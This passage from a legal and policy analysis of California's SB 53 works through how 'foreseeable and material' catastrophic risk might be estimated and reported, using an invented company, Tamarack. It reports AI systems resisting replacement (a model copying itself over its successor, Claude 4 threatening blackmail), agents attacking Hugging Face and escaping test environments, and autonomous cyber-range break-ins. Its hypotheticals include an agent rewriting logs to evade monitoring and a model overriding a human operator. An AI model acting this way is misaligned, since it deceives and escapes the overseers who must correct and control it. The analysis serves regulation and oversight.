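Suppose the yearly chance of a chemical attack that injures more than 50 people is 1 percent without Tamarack's model and 1.1 percent with it, so the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If most attackers use the model because it is convenient, the yearly chance of such an attack aided by the model might still be 0.9 percent, even though most of those attackers would have succeeded without it. The definition covers the risk that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm. The Attorney General could argue that expert help is a material contribution whether or not the attacker needed it, and Tamarack would argue that unnecessary help is not material.

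SB 53's exclusions settle part of that argument. The exclusion for publicly accessible information covers a model that repeats a page from a textbook. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted a search engine that points someone to deadly pathogens with a model that can synthesize the information and guide the user through making a pathogen. If that contrast reflects the law's meaning, facts scattered across 40 papers are not in a "substantially similar form" to a direct answer about why an experiment failed, and a developer would need to show more than that each fact is available online.

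Under the words "other than a foundation model", developers cannot use one another's models as the baseline for information. If each of ten successive models raised the yearly chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, each release would look minor compared with the one before, but together they would raise the chance by 2 percentage points.

The choice of baseline matters most where older or free models are nearly as good as new ones. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Its later measurements showed a smaller gap, though it warned that open-weight models might not match the frontier's most recent jumps. If a developer could use open-weight models as the baseline, it could argue that its release only brought a danger forward by a few months. The exclusion rules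 out that argument when the danger comes from information the model provides. It does not cover attacks the model carries out itself, so in those cases the developer could still claim that its contribution was not material.

The exclusion for combined software depends instead on how much the model contributed to the harm. It probably applies if a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note and ordinary malware to lock the victim's files. It does not apply if an agent chooses the victim and operates the malware, even though the malware did part of the damage. A developer could measure the model's contribution by having people attempt the same attack with the other tools alone.

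The formula subtracts the old level of risk from the new one, but the act's two exclusions remove particular sources of risk. The act therefore adopts only part of the working group's advice.

### Why a capability is not a probability

Most evidence about frontier models comes from capability tests, which measure what a model can do under set conditions. If a model breaks into a simulated network in every run, its success rate in that test is 100 percent. That figure is not the chance of a real catastrophe, which a developer could estimate with the adapted version of Anterola and colleagues' method from the previous section:

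expected incidents per year = *N* × *s* × *g*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed, and *g* is the share of successes that cross one of the statutory thresholds.

Tamarack's 5 percent came from a calculation like this. The team assumed that 200 criminal groups would use an unprotected model against large companies, that 5 percent would succeed, and that 1 in 200 successes would cause $1.6 billion in damage. That gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.05 expected incidents a year. Safeguards that stop nine in ten groups would reduce the number of groups to 20 and the expected incidents to 0.005 a year.

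| Step | What Tamarack needs to know | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model can do the dangerous task at all | Tests by skilled people with safeguards off |
| Attempt | How many people would try, and how many could get access | Police and intelligence reports; the company's records of blocked requests |
| Success | How often attempts work against real defenses and practical obstacles | Exercises against defended networks; laboratory trials; records of real incidents |
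| Scale | How often a success causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Insurance losses; outbreak models; the history of comparable disasters |

Errors in Tamarack's three inputs multiply. If each input could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The yearly chance of an incident with safeguards could then range from about 0.02 percent to about 13 percent.

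A convincing failure in a capability test is better evidence of how likely a model is to contribute to an attack than a success is. If the model cannot perform a step the attack requires, its contribution is close to zero, however many people want to carry out the attack. If it can perform the step, the attack could still fail at a later one. But failures are often less convincing than they look, because the same model might succeed with better tools or a larger budget.

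Capability test results are much stronger evidence of foreseeability. A developer that has seen its model break into a well-protected network can hardly claim that a reasonable company would have overlooked the possibility.

### Help with weapons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model that does well on such a test may still be of little use to a beginner, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval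 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on one set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices with models scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. These results suggest that some models can provide the "expert-level assistance" that SB 53's definition requires, at least in writing.

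The best evidence on physical laboratory work points the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet without such models. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

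The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is evidence of inherent risk. Participants in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos but no foundation models, which closely matches the baseline in SB 53's exclusion for public information.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent range for that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect.

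The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models still got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the models only repeated standard advice, a developer might argue that the exclusion covers the help that saved those six days.

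The trial is also old by the standards of the field. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the cloning task, in which participants had to join the right pieces of DNA. Laboratory notebooks show that, of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41 percent). The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so it looked as though most of them failed later for lack of manual skill. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez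 and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

This is a good reason not to cite the trial as proof that a 2026 model is safe. But it doesn't prove that a newer model would help novices finish, because the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more able than the rest. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

Biologists disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects the public. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues instead that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' study gives that view some support, because five beginners in its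 control group completed the core tasks within eight weeks without AI help. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The trial tested only novices, but SB 53 covers expert-level help to anyone. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can also let experts test and improve far more designs than before. A developer with reassuring evidence about novices would still need evidence about trained users.

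A ratio such as 1.42 tells us little about the probability of an attack unless we know the starting risk. If the yearly chance of an attack without models is 1 in 100,000, multiplying it by 2.62 gives only about 1 in 38,000. If the chance starts at 1 percent, the same factor adds 1.6 percentage points. The overall risk also may not grow by the same factor, because success in the laboratory is only one step toward an attack.

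*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey meant to connect the trial to the chance of a disaster. The 77 respondents included biosecurity specialists, virologists and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The median respondent had expected 27 percent of the participants with models to finish. Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who took both rounds, the median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's results. The middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread.

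The respondents also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without them. Given that result, their median estimate rose from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent a year. If that increase reflects the models' contribution, it is below a 1 percent floor, but for an outbreak that killed 100,000 people it would mean 400 expected deaths a year.

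That figure shows how a company could turn a laboratory result into a probability and let others check the reasoning. It does not estimate any developer's catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, combines the effects of all companies' models, and leaves out outbreaks that kill between 51 and 99,999 people.

### Autonomous cyberattack

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed limit on one range, The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for an earlier version of the same model. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an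 industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the figures Anterola and colleagues used.

Those networks were small and weakly defended. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, without deliberately leaving a way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the first tests on it, which the institute published in December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

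Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. That rate is still very high, so the main doubt is how well the test represents a real attack.

The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results also concern inherent risk. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier. No person or AI was responding to alerts, some security features were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization.

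Other facts suggest the test might understate the danger. The same agency noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that it had not seen before. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human assistant might have improved their performance.

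It would now be very hard to argue that an autonomous break-in by a model of this class is unforeseeable. That argument was easier to make before December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. A developer might cite that prediction to excuse an earlier mistake, but it could have tested its own model. Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November.

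The tests provide less evidence about how many attempts attackers would make, though they show that the price would deter few attackers. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. An attacker would still need access to the model without effective safeguards.

People are already using AI in real attacks. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, and Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK welfare department's online services for days. These cases make further attempts foreseeable, but the models in "AI-assisted" attacks may have been directed by a human, which could take an attack outside SB 53's cyberattack item. The range tests fit that item better because the models worked without human help.

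The success rate of AI attacks on a defended company is still unknown. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that, in May, the institute said its evidence did not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems". Zero Energy had stronger protections than the earlier ranges, but a security team that noticed the intrusion might have stopped it. The next useful experiment would add such a team and keep the model's public safeguards on.

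The test gives almost no evidence about whether an attack could cause $1 billion in damage. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems at one fictional company. A real company's research might be worth more than $1 billion, and SB 53 counts intangible property. But a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so it isn't clear that the owner has suffered "damage to, or loss of" property, even if the research is worth much less once a competitor has it. An attack that destroyed systems at many companies through a flaw in software they share could pass the threshold more easily. To estimate how often that would happen, a developer would need data on how widely companies share software and how long they take to recover, in addition to success rates on a single network.

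### Loss of control

When the Legislature considered SB 53, most evidence about models evading control came from experiments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described one in which a model due for replacement copied its own code over the new version. In another, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the risk, partly because the evidence is limited. These experiments make it foreseeable that a model might act against its developer's wishes, but they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers set up situations that encouraged such behavior.

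In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, despite whatever precautions OpenAI had in place. The range tests and the laboratory trial deliberately left out safeguards, so this attack is more direct evidence about residual risk, at least for experimental agents under those conditions. A product with other safeguards might behave differently.

OpenAI's response to the Attorney General's lawsuit strengthens the case for foreseeability. Its spokesperson said that every major lab has identified the problem. If so, none of them can easily call it unforeseeable.

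Estimating a probability from the attack is much harder. If an analyst knew of one such attack in a year and treated attacks as independent random events, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average number of attacks per year would run from about 0.03 to 5.6. The analyst would also need to know how many agents companies were running and how closely those agents were watched, since one year's rate would be a poor guide to the next if the number of agents grew tenfold.

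Loss of control doesn't require a criminal, so estimating the risk starts with how often a model itself tries something forbidden. Ordinary testing can miss rare behavior. Suppose Tamarack runs its agent on 10,000 realistic test tasks and sees no escape attempts. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent 500 million tasks a year, that rate would mean 150,000 attempts a year. Nearly all might fail or do no damage, but the clean test record would not establish that the risk was small. Tamarack would also need evidence about how often its monitoring catches an attempt and how much an uncaught agent can reach.

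The Hugging Face attack does not appear to have come close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Smaller incidents can still help a developer estimate the chance of a very large one if there are enough of them. Insurers often assume that large losses follow a power law, under which the share of incidents above a given size falls in a regular way as the size increases. For incidents that cost at least $1 million, the share that cost more than $1 billion would be

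(1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000)^*α*

where *α* describes how quickly large losses become rare. If *α* is 0.5, about 1 such incident in 32 passes $1 billion. If it is 1, the figure is 1 in 1,000, and if it is 1.5, about 1 in 32,000. One attack cannot show which value is right for AI agents. Developers would have to record many smaller incidents and what each one cost, and even then the estimate would assume that the largest losses follow the same pattern as the rest.

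## What each disclosure duty does with the definition

Suppose Tamarack, the invented AI company, tests a new model, and its safety team concludes that the model poses no foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Tamarack's revenue and the computing power it used stay the same, and those two facts trigger most of SB 53's duties. The conclusion makes more difference once something has gone wrong. Under the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, the duties work like this:

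| Duty | What triggers it | What remains if Tamarack finds no catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer | The whole document, and the duty to comply with it |
| Transparency report: basic facts | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | All of them |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | The same, for a large frontier developer | A summary of the assessments and of the finding that there is no such risk |
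| Summaries for OES | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of each assessment, including reassuring ones |
| Incident reports | A critical safety incident | Reports of weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills someone; other reports depend on a catastrophic risk |
| Ban on false statements | A statement about catastrophic risk or, for a large developer, about its framework | The whole ban, which also covers a claim that no risk exists |
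| Whistleblower protection | Reasonable cause to believe there is a serious danger or a violation | Full protection for an employee who has good reason to disagree |

If the safety team had reached the opposite conclusion, Tamarack could still release the model. SB 53 does not ban the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, but a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Tamarack promised in its framework to withhold any model above a certain threshold, releasing one would violate that duty. Tamarack could change the framework first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, and it is unclear which version would apply in the meantime.

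### The framework and the transparency report

A framework has to cover ten topics. Some of them, such as industry standards, internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, have little to do with whether a particular model is dangerous. Even the rule on capability thresholds still applies despite Tamarack's conclusion, because a threshold can describe an ability that only a future model will have. But the framework may not require any safeguards if no model reaches a threshold, because the act ties safeguards to the results of the assessments.

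SB 53 as enacted defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page explaining that Tamarack has no such risks to assess would not be a protocol for assessing them, though a short and undemanding protocol might comply. The enacted text is stricter on this point than a California Assembly committee analysis might suggest. The analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which could be read as letting a company simply write that it does not assess them.

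The framework duty applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Developers need a procedure for finding out, and the framework is supposed to contain it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress complained the bill would make developers spend time "preparing for hypothetical risks", which is a fair description of this duty.

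The basic part of a transparency report does not depend on risk. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer does not have to include anything else, so its report can comply without mentioning catastrophic risk.

A large developer must also summarize its "assessments of catastrophic risks" and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. An assessment that finds no catastrophic risk is still an assessment, so Tamarack would have a weak argument if it claimed that it had nothing to summarize. It has to publish the reassuring result, and outsiders can then compare it with their own tests of the model.

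However, the duty covers only assessments that Tamarack carried out under its framework. If the framework calls for tests on weapons and cyberattacks but none on loss of control, the report can leave out loss of control. Tamarack may also redact details where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted version for five years. Safety would rarely justify redacting a negative result, because evidence that a model can't do something dangerous is of little use to an attacker.

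### Internal use and false statements

The duty to inform OES about internal use covers "any assessment", including one with a reassuring result, but a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The framework rules close most of this gap. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and then do what it described. How much OES learns therefore depends largely on how much assessment each developer promises in its framework.

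Few people will see these summaries, because OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The act lets OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. If Tamarack tells OES every three months that its internal agents pose no catastrophic risk, hardly anyone outside the company will be able to challenge the claim.

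The ban on false statements provides some protection because it can apply beyond published documents, for example to a confidential summary or a remark in an interview. It also doesn't require a catastrophic risk to exist. A developer that falsely says "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" can break the law, because that is a statement about catastrophic risk, unless the good-faith exception applies. Silence is harder to challenge, though a report that includes reassuring test results and omits alarming ones could be misleading.

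For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they followed their frameworks. Suppose Tamarack commits in its framework to an outside review of every new model, then falsely announces that one took place. If the false statement is material, Tamarack has broken the law even if the model is harmless.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Tamarack's conclusion could exempt it from filing some incident reports. Two of the four categories of critical safety incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and the other two depend on someone being hurt.

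| Category | Must anyone be hurt? | Must there be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them | Yes | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | No, property damage can be enough | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No |
| Deception of the developer | No | Yes, and the deception must show that it has materially increased |

In the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories, one bodily injury, even a minor one, is enough to require a report. If a developer loses control of a model and the model breaks a technician's finger, the developer must file a report. The developer doesn't have to file one if the model instead destroys $900 million worth of equipment without hurting anyone, unless the deception category applies.

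The weight-theft category has a similar gap. If thieves copy a model that can help design a nerve agent, the developer doesn't have to tell OES until the theft leads to an injury, which could be months later. Failed attacks can also go unreported. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions in its recitals "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". If the police stop such an attempt before anyone is harmed, it normally isn't a critical safety incident, even if the developer knows about it.

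The gap also affects the 24-hour alert, which the statute requires when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review describes the deadline as applying when an incident "involves death or serious bodily injury", which leaves out the imminent-risk test. Because the alert covers only critical safety incidents, an event must first fit one of the four categories. If an agent escapes and starts interfering with a dam's controls, the loss-of-control category does not apply until somebody is hurt. Before then, the 24-hour rule can apply only if the agent deceived its developer in the way the statute describes, or if a catastrophic risk has already caused enough property damage to count.

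### An accident that kills 60 people

One category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Read literally, it excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, because a risk must be foreseeable and material to count as a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a city uses Tamarack's model to run the ventilation in a road tunnel, with a human operator who can take over at any time. A truck catches fire, and a combination of sensor readings that even a careful tester would not have tried causes the model to block the operator's commands and reverse the fans. Smoke fills the escape route and 60 people die. Tamarack says this was not a catastrophic risk because no reasonable developer would have anticipated it.

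Tamarack's description of the event is probably too detailed. California courts usually ask whether the general character of an accident was foreseeable, and a model that stops obeying the operator of safety equipment is a fairly ordinary worry. Few AI disasters would be unforeseeable if described that generally. But Tamarack could still argue that the risk was immaterial because the event was very unlikely.

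Foreseeability is also hard to judge because the duty to report arises after the accident, when everyone knows that it could happen. But "materialization" implies a risk that already existed, so it makes more sense to ask, as negligence courts do, what a reasonable developer would have foreseen before the accident.

Hindsight is more useful for judging how large the risk was. Suppose that before the accident Tamarack was 99 percent sure the yearly chance was 1 in a million. It gave a 1 percent chance to the possibility that it had misunderstood the model and the true figure was 1 in 50. After the accident, the probability that it had misunderstood the model is

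(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.5 percent

A risk of 1 in 50 exceeds the 1 percent floor and, at 1.2 expected deaths a year, passes the expected-harm test discussed earlier. The accident is therefore good evidence that the risk was material all along, but not that Tamarack should have known about it.

A court might also read the category more loosely and treat any actual catastrophe of a listed kind as a catastrophic risk that materialized. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, and according to its findings, reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Officials most need to hear about the disasters that surprised everyone. But this reading would ignore the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition.

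Tamarack must report the tunnel accident under the loss-of-control category because people died when the model blocked its operator. The report is due within 15 days of discovering the accident, whether or not it was foreseeable. The Legislature did not define "loss of control", so Tamarack might reply that only the city lost control of the model. But nothing in the category limits the phrase to loss of control by the developer.

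Other versions of the accident produce different results:

| How the 60 people die | Must Tamarack report it? |
|---|---|
| The model blocks the operator's commands | Yes, as a loss of control |
| Thieves steal the weights and use the altered copy to reverse the fans | Yes, because the theft led to deaths |
| The model obeys the operator throughout but miscalculates where the smoke will go | Probably not |
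| A terrorist uses the model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and releases it in the tunnel | Only if the risk was foreseeable and material |

Tamarack probably does not have to report the miscalculation, even if the accident was entirely foreseeable, because the event does not fit the definition's list of conduct. The model did not escape anyone's control or help with a weapon, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft.

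The "foreseeable and material" qualifier matters most in the chemical attack. The model did what its user wanted and nobody stole its weights, so only the materialized-risk category could apply. Tamarack can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because the statute covers help with chemical weapons, but it can argue that the risk was not material because it had assessed the chance at 1 in a million. Similarly, if an escaped agent destroys $1.6 billion worth of records and equipment without injuring anyone or deceiving Tamarack, the company owes a report only if the risk was foreseeable and material.

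It is also unclear whether smaller disasters qualify. If the chemical attack killed 12 people because rescuers arrived quickly, a catastrophic risk may have existed without fully materializing. The definition concerns more than 50 casualties, so 12 deaths probably don't qualify, but someone could argue that they resulted from the same danger.

### Deception that hurts nobody

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as only those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". This description omits deception, the category most likely to give the state an early warning.

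A deceptive model can trigger a report without injuring anyone, because the test is whether its behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and risk can increase before any harm occurs. Suppose Tamarack estimates a 0.05 percent yearly chance that its agent will escape and cause $1.6 billion in damage, assuming its monitoring stops 99 of every 100 attempts. An engineer then discovers that the agent has been rewriting its activity logs, and the company recalculates and finds that the monitoring stops only 60 of every 100. Forty attempts now get through instead of one, so the estimated chance rises to 2 percent.

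Tamarack may have honestly believed that its agent posed no catastrophic risk, but the altered logs undermine the evidence for that belief. Tamarack would have to report the deception if a 2 percent chance is material, as it is under both numerical tests. If the agent had only hidden a failed programming task, the deception might not show a material increase in risk, in which case Tamarack would not have to report it.

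The category also covers only a model that deceives its developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which spares companies from reporting every time such a test succeeds. That exclusion shouldn't cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else, such as hacking skill, because the testers did not design that test to provoke it.

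It is less clear when the 15 days begin. Tamarack may not finish recalculating the risk until weeks after the engineer finds the altered logs, and the company could say that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it had the new estimate. That reading would let a developer delay its report by delaying the calculation. It seems better to start the 15 days once the facts would lead a reasonable developer to see that the risk had materially increased.

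### Whistleblowers who disagree with the company

Tamarack's conclusion does not bind its employees. The act protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's developer rules or that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

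When an employee relies on danger, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the resulting danger must be specific and substantial and must threaten public health or safety. A general worry that AI is moving too fast would probably not be specific. The health or safety requirement seems to leave out purely financial loss. For example, a model that could wipe out $3 billion in business records might pose a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety.

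An employee who reports a violation does not need to prove any danger. If Tamarack skipped a test that its framework requires, its staff can report that even if they think the model is safe.

The trade groups that called these terms inherently subjective had a point, since two engineers can disagree about whether the same test results show a substantial danger. But an employee only needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is substantial, and a judge can check that against what the employee knew at the time. The vagueness may also hurt employees more than companies, because employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on what the words mean. If they guess wrong, they may lose both their jobs and their legal protection.

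The act reduces that danger somewhat. Once an employee shows that protected activity probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee also needs only a good-faith belief to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, and the company must then send the employee monthly updates on its investigation.

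Critics complain that the law protects too few people. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Newsom had convened recommended extending its protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). SB 53's protection also leaves out employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents. They can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but a dangerous release may not break any law. If a programmer at Tamarack thinks a new model will help someone commit mass murder, and the company has followed its framework and published honest reports, SB 53 does not protect the programmer for reporting the danger.

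SB 53 protects whistleblower disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues inside the company. It does not list journalists or OES as recipients, although OES accepts incident reports from the public.

### The second definition in the Labor Code

The whistleblower rules define catastrophic risk separately, in section 1107 of the Labor Code. That definition refers to foundation models instead of frontier models but is otherwise the same in substance. The term may be left over from the March 2025 bill, which also used it.

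Suppose Tamarack also sells a general-purpose model that it trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the frontier threshold. Tamarack does not have to cover that model in its framework or transparency reports, or report incidents involving it. SB 53 still protects a covered employee who reports the model because they reasonably believe it creates a specific and substantial danger. That protection does not extend to employees of a company that has never trained a frontier model, because the rules apply only to frontier developers.

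Section 1107 also has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Its weight-theft category covers theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death or injury. The Labor Code uses this definition to identify covered employees, so a security engineer whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial loss could qualify for protection. The definition does not expand what companies must report to OES.

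### Reporting to OES in 2026

OES takes incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal, which developers and the public can reach from its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. An incident report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

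There appear to be no public figures on how many reports OES has received. The public records law does not cover the filings, so outsiders cannot use it to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Bonta used a subpoena in his wider inquiry into the company. An investigator would want far more than a short incident report, so the subpoena doesn't establish that OpenAI failed to file one.

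State officials have treated the definition as too narrow. In a September executive order, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on updating it "to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If such an escape hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, the developer generally has to report it only if the deception category applies.

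Jefferson Public Radio reports that the November panel recommended requiring reports of more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Widening the definition would matter more for cases like Hugging Face, because a shorter deadline doesn't affect incidents that nobody has to report. Ziosi and co-authors also wrote that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

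OpenAI has supported a change that would avoid some of these problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engineers can look for that conduct without first deciding whether a catastrophe is foreseeable or how likely it is. The proposal, as quoted, covers only monitoring, so lawmakers would still have to decide which findings a company must report.

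OES does not appear to have published its first annual report on critical safety incidents yet. The act requires the reports "beginning January 1, 2027", whereas the Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" that date, so OES could argue that a report later in 2027 was on time. The Attorney General must publish a similar annual report on whistleblower disclosures, beginning on the same date.

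The act requires OES to send its reports to the Legislature and the Governor but not to publish them, although the Los Angeles Times wrote that OES would. The reports must contain anonymized and aggregated information, and because so few companies train frontier models, OES may have to leave out a good deal. The reports will also cover only incidents that OES has reviewed. If a developer decides that an event was not a critical safety incident, the reports will omit it unless someone else reports it and OES chooses to review it.

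## How developers have turned the phrase into thresholds

In practice, each developer uses its own frontier AI framework to decide whether a risk counts as catastrophic, so these frameworks are the closest SB 53 has to a working definition of "foreseeable and material". OpenAI, Google and xAI have published frameworks that describe dangerous abilities or behavior, but none gives a probability at which a catastrophe becomes likely enough to matter.

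### What became of the statutory words

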